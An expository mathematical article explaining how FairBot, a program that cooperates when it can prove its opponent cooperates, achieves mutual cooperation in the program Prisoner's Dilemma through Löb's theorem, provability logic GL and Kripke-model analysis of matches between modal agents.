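# FairBot and Löb's theorem: how provability logic yields cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

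## A Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, and the logic of provability

FairBot is a program that plays the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. It reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even when their code differs. The proof uses provability logic, a branch of mathematical logic, and in particular Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about what a system of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs.

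### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and each cares only about their own payoff. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose neither player can see what the other will do. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, so defection dominates cooperation. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 2 each. Because the game is played only once, neither player can reward or punish the other in a later round.

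Some theorists have resisted this conclusion. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, discussed the argument that if Row and Column are equally rational and face the same situation, they will reach the same decision. Either both get 2 or both get 1, so Row should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". A defender of dominance will reply that Row's choice does not change Column's, however alike the two players are, and Barasz and colleagues concede that arguing from similarity alone is controversial. They make the stronger assumption that each player can inspect how the other decides.

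### Programs that read each other

Suppose each player now submits a program, called an *agent*, instead of a move. Each agent receives the other's source code as input and outputs C or D, and the table determines the payoffs. Several people came up with this setting independently. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches the topic, dates the first proposal to about 1984 and counts about three rediscoveries in an interview, Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard with the idea and Moshe Tennenholtz with its formal version.

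Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, defined a program equilibrium as a choice of programs, one per player, such that no player could raise their own payoff by handing in a different program while the others keep theirs. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of programs. Two copies of DefectBot (DB), the agent that always defects, form one, so the old outcome survives. But Howard, R. Preston McAfee and Tennenholtz each described a program that supports a better one. Its usual name is now CliqueBot:

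```
CliqueBot(X):
    if source code of X = source code of CliqueBot:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If both players hand in CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to any other text, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. The dominance argument does not apply here because it holds the opponent's move fixed while the player's own move varies, and CliqueBot's move depends on the text it reads. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

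Equilibrium alone is a weak test, though. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least as much as they could get if everyone else tried to punish them. In Oesterheld's example from Filan's interview, one player cooperates 60% of the time and the other always cooperates. With the payoffs above, they average 2.4 and 1.2 respectively. The second player still has no reason to switch, because they would be punished and get at most 1.

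The more practical problem with CliqueBot is that it compares texts. Two copies that differ only by a comment or an extra space defect against each other, although any programmer would call them the same program. The same happens if one copy says "if equal, cooperate, else defect" and the other says "if different, defect, else cooperate". Players who want the payoff of 2 each must therefore agree on the exact text beforehand. A programmer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that a person then has to do all the reasoning about who deserves cooperation before the game starts.

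It seems more natural to look at what the opponent does. A program can run its opponent, with its own source code as the opponent's input, and copy the resulting move. Such a program cooperates with CooperateBot (CB), the agent that always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot. Against another program of the same design it never finishes, because each run starts a run of the other program and no run reaches a move. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld presents a simple repair from his paper *Robust Program Equilibrium*. With some small probability, each program acts without simulating its opponent, so the chain of simulations ends. Levine (2026) explains how such programs work in *Math for AI Safety*.

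### FairBot and the puzzle it poses

FairBot (FB) looks for a proof about the opponent and does not run it:

```
FairBot(X):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Here "X(FairBot) = C" means that X outputs C when given FairBot's source code. FairBot's definition can refer to FairBot itself because a program can rebuild its own full text by containing a template of itself with a gap and inserting a quoted copy of the template into that gap. Programmers call this quining. The diagonal lemma makes the same kind of self-reference possible for formulas.

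The "else" in this pseudocode is a problem because a search through all possible proofs never ends if no proof exists, so the program might never give an answer. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by treating agents as formulas of arithmetic with one free variable. An agent cooperates if its formula is true when the number that encodes the opponent is substituted for the variable. A FairBot that gives up after checking all proofs up to a set length halts, but it needs a separate analysis.

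FairBot easily finds a proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates too. If the proof system is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, FairBot cannot find a proof that a defecting opponent cooperates, so it defects and is therefore unexploitable.

When FairBot plays against FairBot, each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. Each seems to be waiting for the other, much as the two simulators were. Mutual cooperation fits the definition, but at first sight so does mutual defection, because perhaps neither proof exists and both programs therefore defect. Levine remarks that the set-up offers no obvious way to start constructing a proof.

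Still, a proof about a program can use general facts about it, such as which proofs would make it cooperate if they existed, instead of following its run step by step. To use such facts, the proof system must be able to express statements about its own proofs.

### Proofs as numbers

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard axiom system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms describe zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule of logic.

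Statements in PA are only about numbers, so to express statements about proofs in PA, we encode the proofs as numbers, which is called Gödel numbering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* explains that the method must be purely mechanical and starts by giving each symbol a number. A common next step is to use the symbol numbers as exponents of successive primes. If "0" has number 1 and "=" has number 2, the formula "0=0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. The same method encodes a list of formulas as a single number.

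Checking a proof is also mechanical, so there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) which holds when p encodes a correct PA proof of the formula encoded by x. The sentence □P, read "P is provable", abbreviates "there is a number p such that Proof(p, the number of P)". Programs and their runs have code numbers too. "X(FairBot) = C" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, and FairBot's definition becomes an equivalence:

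FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C]

"PA proves P", □P and "P is true" are easy to confuse. The first, written PA ⊢ P, is a statement about PA made from outside the system. It means that there is a finite PA proof whose last line is P. The sentence □P is itself a sentence of arithmetic, so it can occur as a line in a PA proof, and PA may or may not be able to prove it. "P is true" is a claim about the natural numbers, and it concerns proofs only if P does.

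□P is true exactly when PA ⊢ P. If PA is sound, then PA ⊢ P implies that P is true. The converse fails, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G, so G is in effect the statement that G is unprovable. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true.

Reasoning with □ takes three facts, known as the derivability conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces to Löb's paper:

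1. If PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P. A proof of P is a particular number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number encodes a proof.
2. PA ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Given a proof of "if P then Q" and a proof of P, one puts them end to end and adds Q as the last line, and PA can prove that this always works.
3. PA ⊢ □P → □□P. If P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. This is condition 1, carried out inside PA.

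Condition 1 applies only when PA proves P. PA does not prove P → □P for every sentence P. For example, the implication is false for Gödel's sentence G, because G is true and □G is false.

### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case: if PA proves that a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, what follows about the sentence? "FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself" is a sentence of this kind, so Henkin's question already contains the puzzle about the two FairBots. The truth of such a sentence looks like an open matter. M. H. Löb answered the question with a more general theorem:

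**Löb's theorem.** If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The hypothesis of Löb's theorem is that PA proves "if P is provable, then P". By the theorem, PA proves this implication only when it already proves P, and then the implication is trivial, since a proved P follows from any assumption. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA's proofs believes the implication for every P, and one would expect PA to prove it for every P too.

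So PA cannot in general prove that if it proves a statement, the statement is true. For example, the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a result in combinatorics, is true, but PA does not prove it. PA therefore does not prove even the conditional statement that if PA proves this theorem, the theorem holds.

Löb's theorem is just as odd when used as a proof technique. To prove P, one may assume □P, derive P from it, and then drop the assumption. In ordinary reasoning this would look circular.

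Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is logically equivalent to ¬□⊥, since whatever implies a contradiction is false, and ¬□⊥ expresses that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves its own consistency, then it also proves a contradiction, so a consistent PA cannot prove that it is consistent.

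FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove that it does. Such a proof would have to rule out a proof in PA of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates", which amounts to proving PA consistent. PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, can prove that FairBot defects. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up through PA+n.

### The logic GL

Arguments about □ rarely depend on what the sentences inside the boxes are about. Gödel–Löb provability logic, or GL, is a small formal system that keeps only the pattern. Its formulas consist of letters p, q and so on, the symbol ⊥, the usual connectives (not, and, or, if–then) and □. Its axioms are all formulas of these forms:

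- every tautology of propositional logic, such as A → A;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A.

It has two rules. From A and A → B, infer B; and from a theorem A, infer □A.

The last axiom is Löb's theorem in the form that PA itself can prove. The list omits derivability condition 3, □A → □□A, because it follows from the rest. Let B be A ∧ □A. Then A implies □B → B, because □B yields □A, and A together with □A is B. By the second rule and the distribution axiom, □A therefore implies □(□B → B). Löb's axiom then gives □B, which implies □□A.

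GL omits the principle □A → A because adding it as an axiom would make the logic inconsistent. One instance would be □⊥ → ⊥. The second rule would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would turn that into □⊥, and the same instance would then yield ⊥. Logics of knowledge usually include the corresponding principle, that whatever someone knows is true, so readers used to those logics may wrongly expect it in GL.

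GL is useful for agents because it is *arithmetically sound*. If we replace the letters in any theorem of GL with sentences of arithmetic and read □ as provability in PA, the result is a theorem of PA. The derivability conditions and the provable form of Löb's theorem guarantee this for each axiom and rule. For instance, if p is "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", a short calculation in GL can yield a fact that PA proves about the two programs. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that a formula is a theorem of GL if every such substitution into it gives a theorem of PA. No algorithm can decide in general what PA proves, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that decides what GL proves by searching through finite diagrams called Kripke models.

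## FairBot against FairBot, with the same code or different code

### Two identical copies

Let P be the sentence "FB(FB) = C", meaning that FairBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself. FairBot's definition is FB(X) = C ↔ □[X(FB) = C], and substituting FB for X gives P ↔ □P. PA proves this equivalence from FairBot's source code, so PA ⊢ □P → P. Löb's theorem then gives PA ⊢ P. Both copies search for a proof of P, so both find one and cooperate.

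Vladimir Slepnev proved this first. Barasz and colleagues reproduce his proof with permission and credit an unpublished draft. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues date that draft to 2012 in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Slepnev had already posted the idea in 2010 as two puzzles on the online forum LessWrong, under the title *AI cooperation in practice*. In the first, a program searches all proofs up to some huge length and returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and 0 otherwise. In the second, two programs with different code, and perhaps different proof systems, each return 1 if they find a proof that both return the same value. Slepnev had studied the subject for four days and offered only a "tentative proof" that all these programs return 1.

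### The proof of Löb's theorem

The argument for cooperation is very short because Löb's theorem does most of the work. The theorem's own proof takes twelve lines.

Suppose PA ⊢ □P → P. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → P). In FairBot's case, L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then FairBot cooperates with its copy". The reasons in the table refer to the three derivability conditions. Condition 1 is that if PA proves Q, then PA proves □Q. Condition 2 is □(Q → R) → (□Q → □R), and condition 3 is □Q → □□Q.

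| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | choice of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | condition 1, line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | condition 2, line 2 |
| 4 | □(□L → P) → (□□L → □P) | condition 2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | condition 3 |
| 7 | □L → □P | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □P → P | hypothesis |
| 9 | □L → P | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | line 9, choice of L |
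| 11 | □L | condition 1, line 10 |
| 12 | P | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any sentence P and don't mention agents. They show that a proof of L would yield a proof of P. A comment under *Intuitive cooperation*, an informal account of these results, explains that if you had a proof of L, you could prove both "if L is provable, then P" and "L is provable", and therefore P.

The proof uses the hypothesis only at line 8. For FairBot, the hypothesis is the fact that a proof of cooperation makes the program cooperate. L is equivalent to line 9, so PA proves L with no remaining assumption. PA can then also prove that L is provable, and P follows from line 9.

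### Why the programs do not deadlock

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty how a FairBot with a limit on proof length would play against its copy. After a few minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed incorrectly that it would defect. They usually reasoned that to cooperate, FairBot would have to prove that FairBot proves that FairBot proves, and so on, which no finite proof could do.

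Two copies of FairBot do not deadlock, because neither has to wait for the other to finish before taking its next step. Programs that simulate each other get stuck in a similar way to deadlock, but FairBot never runs its opponent. It checks candidate proofs one at a time, and each check takes a finite time that does not depend on the other program's progress. One copy can test whether 0, 1, 2 and so on encode a proof of P while the other does the same on a different computer, or a week later. The twelve lines above, together with a proof of line 8 from FairBot's source code, expand into a finite list of formulas. A number encodes that list, and each search eventually reaches that number.

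The proof also avoids the endless stack because L refers to its own provability. The proof needs only one box inside another, at lines 4 to 6, and condition 3 supplies it.

### Why they do not both defect

Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection by showing that PA has a proof of P. Mutual defection seemed to fit FairBot's definition because P ↔ □P also holds if both sides are false, but □P is false only if no such proof exists.

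Barasz and colleagues remark that FairBot's "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between the two outcomes. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Löb's argument for defection would require PA ⊢ □¬P → ¬P, that is, PA would have to prove "if FairBot provably defects, then it defects". FairBot's code doesn't support this, because the program does nothing with a proof of defection. In fact, PA cannot prove it. PA already proves P, so the implication would give PA ⊢ ¬□¬P. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that PA fails to prove ¬P would be a proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

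The programs in the second puzzle respond to a *proof* that their outputs match, and two outputs can match without any proof of it. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post argued that if both programs returned 0, they would be returning the same value, so both should have returned 1. Slepnev replied that this confuses truth with provability. For example, when such a program meets DefectBot, it defects if the proof system is sound, so the two moves match. But the program cannot prove that they match, because it would first have to prove that its own proof system is sound.

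Slepnev's rule looks different from FairBot's, since two defectors also act alike, but *Is there only one FairBot?*, a later LessWrong post, shows that the rules are equivalent. Write p for "the program cooperates" and q for "its opponent cooperates". Slepnev's rule is p ↔ □(p ↔ q), and FairBot's is p ↔ □q. To check that FairBot's behaviour satisfies Slepnev's rule, put □q for p. The result is □q ↔ □(□q ↔ q), and GL proves both directions:

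- If □q holds, then □□q does too, by condition 3. Both sides of □q ↔ q are then provable, and so is the equivalence.
- If □(□q ↔ q) holds, then so does □(□q → q), and Löb's axiom gives □q.

GL allows only one solution to an equation of this kind, up to provable equivalence, so Slepnev's program is a FairBot.

### The mirror-image rule

If the cooperation comes from the positive criterion, then a program that needs a proof to *defect* should end up defecting. Critch and colleagues call this program CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection":

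```
CUPOD(X):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "X(CUPOD) = D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other. Let Q be "CUPOD(CUPOD) = D". The definition gives Q ↔ □Q, so PA ⊢ □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ Q. Both copies find the proof and defect. Critch and colleagues proved this for a CUPOD that searches only proofs up to a set length, provided that the limit is large enough. CUPOD seems kinder than FairBot, because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If its proof system is sound, it never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues say that many readers therefore expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

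The symmetry between the two results is exact in a suitable proof system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends PA with one constant for each move and an axiom that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which. Exchanging C and D throughout a proof in this system gives another proof of the same length, so exchanging them in the code of both players exchanges them in the outcome. FairBot's cooperation with its copy thus becomes CUPOD's defection against its copy. Duclaux and colleagues checked these results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The payoffs don't affect the results because neither program contains them.

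The same symmetry determines the outcome of FairBot against CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had conjectured but could not prove. Exchanging C and D turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. With the usual payoffs, FairBot gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0. This proof, too, is for programs with a limit on proof length, and it holds for any limit.

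### Is the argument circular?

The reasoning can look circular, because we seem to prove that FairBot cooperates by supposing that its cooperation is provable. If that were allowed, one could presumably prove anything.

The twelve-line proof of Löb's theorem is not circular. Each line is a theorem of PA that follows from the hypothesis and earlier lines, and the only self-reference is in L, which the diagonal lemma constructs by ordinary means. Nor does the theorem let PA prove any sentence whatsoever. It applies only if PA proves □P → P, which PA cannot do for a sentence such as "DefectBot cooperates". PA can prove the implication for FairBot because FairBot's code instructs it to cooperate if a proof exists. That instruction gives the argument a premise independent of its conclusion.

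A reader of *Intuitive cooperation* had a related complaint. Someone who would never tell you that 2 + 2 = 3 can safely say "if I tell you that 2 + 2 = 3, then it is true", and it seems unfair to conclude that they have asserted that 2 + 2 = 3. The complaint is reasonable for people, who can contradict themselves on one subject without going on to assert everything else. But in PA a single contradiction proves every sentence, including 2 + 2 = 3, so the conditional amounts to a guarantee that PA is consistent.

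Critch and colleagues illustrate the reply with two institutions that have each adopted a policy of cooperating once they know that the other will. Representatives inspect both institutions and sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. Members of each institution read it, conclude that the other will cooperate, and so cooperate themselves, which makes the prediction true. The document does not bind either institution. Most of the effort goes into adopting and inspecting the policies. Critch and colleagues conjectured that Löb's theorem itself has a proof of this form, which would refer to itself as a whole and would not need L. It would begin "This proof is a proof of C", from which it would follow that C is provable, and hence that C.

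### Two FairBots with different code

Barasz and colleagues call it a "tidy logical accident" that the two agents are identical, and give a second proof of cooperation that does not depend on this. Without that proof, a sceptic could suspect that two FairBots cooperate only because they are the same program, as two CliqueBots do.

Let FB₁ and FB₂ be two FairBots that different people wrote, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be "FB₁(FB₂) = C" and let B be "FB₂(FB₁) = C". FB₁ cooperates if PA proves B, and FB₂ cooperates if PA proves A. PA can verify both facts from the source code, so it proves each of the following:

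1. (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A), from the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

To get line 3, we apply derivability conditions 1 and 2 to the tautologies (A ∧ B) → A and (A ∧ B) → B. We use Löb's theorem only once, on the sentence "both cooperate". Neither □A → A nor □B → B is a premise, since neither program acts on a proof of its own cooperation.

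The proof of A ∧ B gives a proof of B in one more step, and FB₁ finds it. It also gives a proof of A in one more step, which FB₂ finds, so both cooperate.

No line in this derivation compares the two source codes. The code matters only at line 1, where PA proves from it that each program would cooperate given a proof that its opponent cooperates. The two programs can differ in their comments, variable names, the order in which they try proofs and even the scheme for encoding formulas as numbers. But if PA cannot prove line 1 from their code, the derivation fails there, even if both programs behave like FairBot.

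### Different proof systems

The two programs need not even search for proofs in the same system. Suppose FB₁ searches for proofs in a system T₁ and FB₂ in a system T₂. Barasz and colleagues state a sufficient condition for cooperation, which is that there is a system S with these properties:

- Löb's theorem holds for S.
- Everything that S proves, T₁ and T₂ also prove.
- S can itself prove the previous point.

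Here □ₛ means provability in S. If S proves B, then T₁ proves B, so FB₁ cooperates. This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S ⊢ □ₛB → A, and likewise S ⊢ □ₛA → B. These are the two halves of line 1, with S in place of PA, and the remaining four lines follow as before. So S proves A ∧ B. T₁ and T₂ also prove it, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates.

*Intuitive cooperation* says that, for this condition to hold, the players only need to know "a little arithmetic" and can disagree about everything else. Barasz and colleagues give an extreme example in which two FairBots use systems that contradict each other. One uses PA+1, which is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA with the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. PA itself serves as S. Both systems include all of PA's axioms, and PA can prove that adding an axiom to a system does not invalidate any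 of its proofs, so the two FairBots cooperate.

### Cooperation without safety

One of these two FairBots is unsafe. Its proof system, U, is PA with the added axiom □⊥. U is consistent if PA is. If U were inconsistent, PA could refute □⊥ and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. But U is unsound, because □⊥ is false.

The following program takes advantage of the false axiom:

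```
Exploiter(X):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "0 = 1":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA does not prove 0 = 1, so Exploiter defects against everyone. But PA can prove from Exploiter's code that if PA is inconsistent, then Exploiter cooperates. U has the inconsistency of PA as an axiom, so U proves that Exploiter cooperates. The FairBot that uses U finds this proof and cooperates, so it gets 0 and Exploiter gets 3. A FairBot that uses PA or PA+1 defects against Exploiter, since both systems are sound.

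Plain DefectBot cannot fool this FairBot, which would cooperate only if U proved that DefectBot cooperates. U proves that DefectBot defects, because PA does, so also proving that it cooperates would make U inconsistent. Exploiter defects against every opponent too, but U proves, falsely, that it cooperates.

Cooperation and unexploitability depend on different properties of the proof system. Two FairBots cooperate when the necessary proofs exist, whether or not the system also proves falsehoods. Unexploitability requires that what the system proves about the opponent be true. Levine keeps this assumption suitably narrow, requiring only that PA prove nothing false about the outputs of the programs in question.

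Slepnev also separated the two requirements in the 2012 draft sections posted as *Loebian cooperation, version 2*. Leaving out limits on proof length, the draft defines a group of programs by two conditions, with T as the common proof system:

- The program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.
- T proves that the program cooperates with any opponent for which T can prove that the two make the same move.

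The second condition and Löb's theorem imply that any two programs in the group cooperate. Slepnev also assumes here that T is sound, because the second condition concerns what T proves about a program, and an unsound T could prove something false. The first condition makes the pair a Nash equilibrium because it rules out defecting against an opponent that cooperates, which is the only way a player could get a payoff above 2 by switching programs.

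Two FairBots that use PA are in equilibrium for the same reason. The FairBots with contradictory axioms cooperate but are not in equilibrium, because the player who submitted the PA+1 FairBot would get 3 instead of 2 by submitting Exploiter.

Consistency would be enough for safety if every opponent halted and returned a move. PA can prove what a halting program returns by following its run step by step, so a proof that it returns anything else would produce a contradiction. This argument doesn't apply to Exploiter, because its search for a proof of 0 = 1 never ends. Exploiter counts as defecting because its formula is false, but U has no completed run to check.

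## FairBot among other agents: computing matches with Kripke models

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it would get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault, and they designed another agent, PrudentBot (PB), to correct it:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if Peano arithmetic proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
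        return D
```

The first test is the same as FairBot's, so PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason. The second test concerns how the opponent treats a third party, DefectBot, and CooperateBot fails it by cooperating. It is harder to see what PrudentBot does against FairBot or its own copy, and why the second test uses PA+1. For agents like these, a mechanical method settles any match, so we don't need to find a new proof by Löb's theorem for each pair.

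### Agents as formulas

From here on, X(Z) is short for "X cooperates with Z". The two agents then become:

- FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)
- PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The last box expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from ¬□⊥.

Barasz and colleagues call X a *modal agent* if a formula φ of this sort fixes what it does. For every opponent Z, PA must prove

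X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)),

where Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents and every variable of φ lies inside a □. "Simpler" means of lower *rank*. An agent of rank 0 has no third parties in its formula, and an agent of rank k may have third parties of any rank below k. The ranks prevent a circle in which X's formula mentions Y and Y's mentions X. CooperateBot (φ is ⊤, the true sentence), DefectBot (φ is ⊥) and FairBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1. The formula may also mention X's own move, as long as it is inside a box, because one can always rewrite the formula without it.

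The definition carries over to other games. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* points out that an agent must then know which player it is, and that it may have more than two moves.

### Why the boxes matter

If variables were allowed outside boxes, an agent could match its opponent's move. If p and q are the moves of two such agents, then p ↔ q and q ↔ p, which is true if both cooperate and also if both defect. If one of them does the opposite of its opponent, the equations are p ↔ q and q ↔ ¬p, which have no solution. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge looked for pairs of moves that fit both programs' conditions, and Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several such pairs or none.

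The fixed-point theorem, a standard result about GL, shows that the boxes remove both problems. If every p in φ(p) lies inside a box, there is a formula ψ, not containing p, for which GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent. To apply this to a match between X and Y, we first work out the matches with third parties, then substitute Y's formula into X's. The result is an equation for X(Y) alone, and its solution ψ contains no variables, only ⊥, □ and the connectives. For FairBot against its copy, ψ is ⊤. For FairBot against DefectBot, ψ is □⊥, so FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA is inconsistent.

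The sentence "X cooperates with Y", which comes from the actual source code, satisfies the same equation, so PA proves that it is equivalent to ψ. The outcome of a match between modal agents therefore depends only on their formulas. For example, two FairBots cooperate even if they are written differently.

### CliqueBot and JustBot

Barasz and colleagues call two agents *behaviourally equivalent* if PA proves that they make the same move against every opponent. A modal agent must make the same move against behaviourally equivalent opponents, because its formula refers to them only through their moves.

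CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it can treat two opponents differently even when they make the same move against everyone. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy with an extra comment, even if that copy still tests for the original text and so behaves just as CliqueBot does.

JustBot (JB) shows what one gives up by considering only modal agents. It cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*:

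JB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

FairBot's formula has the same right-hand side as JustBot's, so the two make the same move against every opponent, modal or not. An opponent may still respond to them differently. For example, a program might cooperate with FairBot's exact text and defect against everything else. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it. But the program defects against JustBot, which gets 0.

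No modal agent can exploit JustBot in this way, because it would have to treat two behaviourally equivalent agents differently. JustBot is therefore safe only in a tournament of modal agents, whereas FairBot is safe against any agent, assuming that PA is sound.

### Filling in a chain of worlds

A Kripke model avoids the laborious algebra of finding ψ. It is a set of worlds, some of which are accessible from others, and □P holds at a world if P holds at every world accessible from it. For matches between modal agents, a single chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2, and so on is enough. The worlds accessible from world n are all those with lower numbers, so none are accessible from world 0.

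Every boxed sentence holds at world 0, even □⊥, because no world is visible from there in which the sentence inside the box could fail. World 0 thus represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent and proves everything, which PA cannot rule out. At world 1 and above, □⊥ is false because world 0 is visible and ⊥ is false there.

We fill in both agents' moves from world 0 upward. Because every variable is inside a box, the moves at world n depend only on the moves at lower worlds, which we already have. Each step therefore determines exactly one move for each agent, so the equations have exactly one solution on the chain.

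The values also stop changing. Once a boxed sentence is false at some world, it is false at every higher world, since the same counterexample lies below those worlds too. Each boxed sentence can therefore change only once, from true to false, and a formula contains only finitely many of them. If every boxed sentence involved has the same value at two neighbouring worlds, the values stay the same at all higher worlds. Having the same moves at both worlds isn't enough, as PrudentBot's match with CooperateBot will show.

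*Infinite modal combat* considers what would happen if formulas could be infinite. One would like an agent, "TailBot", that cooperates exactly when its opponent's moves eventually settle on C. But if TailBot were possible, then "EpimenidesBot", which defects exactly when TailBot would cooperate, would be possible too. Two copies of EpimenidesBot could not settle on C, since each would then have to defect, and they could not settle on D either.

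### Why the settled value is the real move

GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite Kripke model in which no world sees itself and each world sees everything seen by the worlds it sees. The truth of a variable-free formula at a world depends only on the length of the longest path down from that world, so it is enough to check the single chain. By Solovay's theorem, PA and GL prove the same variable-free formulas. Therefore PA proves the outcome of a match exactly when that outcome holds at every world of the chain.

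Löb's theorem becomes ordinary induction on this chain. If P holds at each world whenever it holds at all lower ones, then P holds at world 0, which has no lower worlds, and therefore at world 1, and so on.

If an outcome holds only from some world onward, proving it requires a system stronger than PA. PA+1 adds the sentence ¬□⊥ to PA, which is false at world 0 and true at every other world. PA+2 in effect adds ¬□□⊥, which is false at worlds 0 and 1. In general, the axioms of PA+n exclude worlds 0 to n − 1, and PA+n proves an outcome exactly when it holds at world n and every world above it.

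Suppose that an agent's move settles on D from world n onward. PA+n then proves that the agent defects. If PA is sound, it is consistent, so the axiom that PA+1 adds is true and PA+1 is sound as well. Repeating this step shows that PA+n is sound, so the agent does defect.

### Five matches

Each cell gives the first agent's move, then the second's.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Actual moves | First system to prove them |
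|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB–FB | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | PA |
| FB–DB | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | PA+1 |
| PB–FB | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | PA |
| PB–PB | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | PA |
| PB–CB | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C | PA+2 |

When FairBot plays FairBot (FB–FB), both boxes hold automatically at world 0, so both agents cooperate. At world 1, each box holds because the other agent cooperates at world 0, so both cooperate again. The same reasoning applies at every higher world.

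**FB–DB.** DefectBot defects at every world. FairBot's box holds at world 0, because no worlds are visible from there, and fails from world 1 onward, so FairBot cooperates only at world 0. That cooperation is why PA cannot prove that FairBot defects.

**PB–FB.** PrudentBot's first test is the same as FairBot's. Its second test requires ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB) to hold at every lower world. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only at world 0, where ¬□⊥ is false, so the implication holds at every world and the second test always succeeds. The match therefore proceeds like FB–FB.

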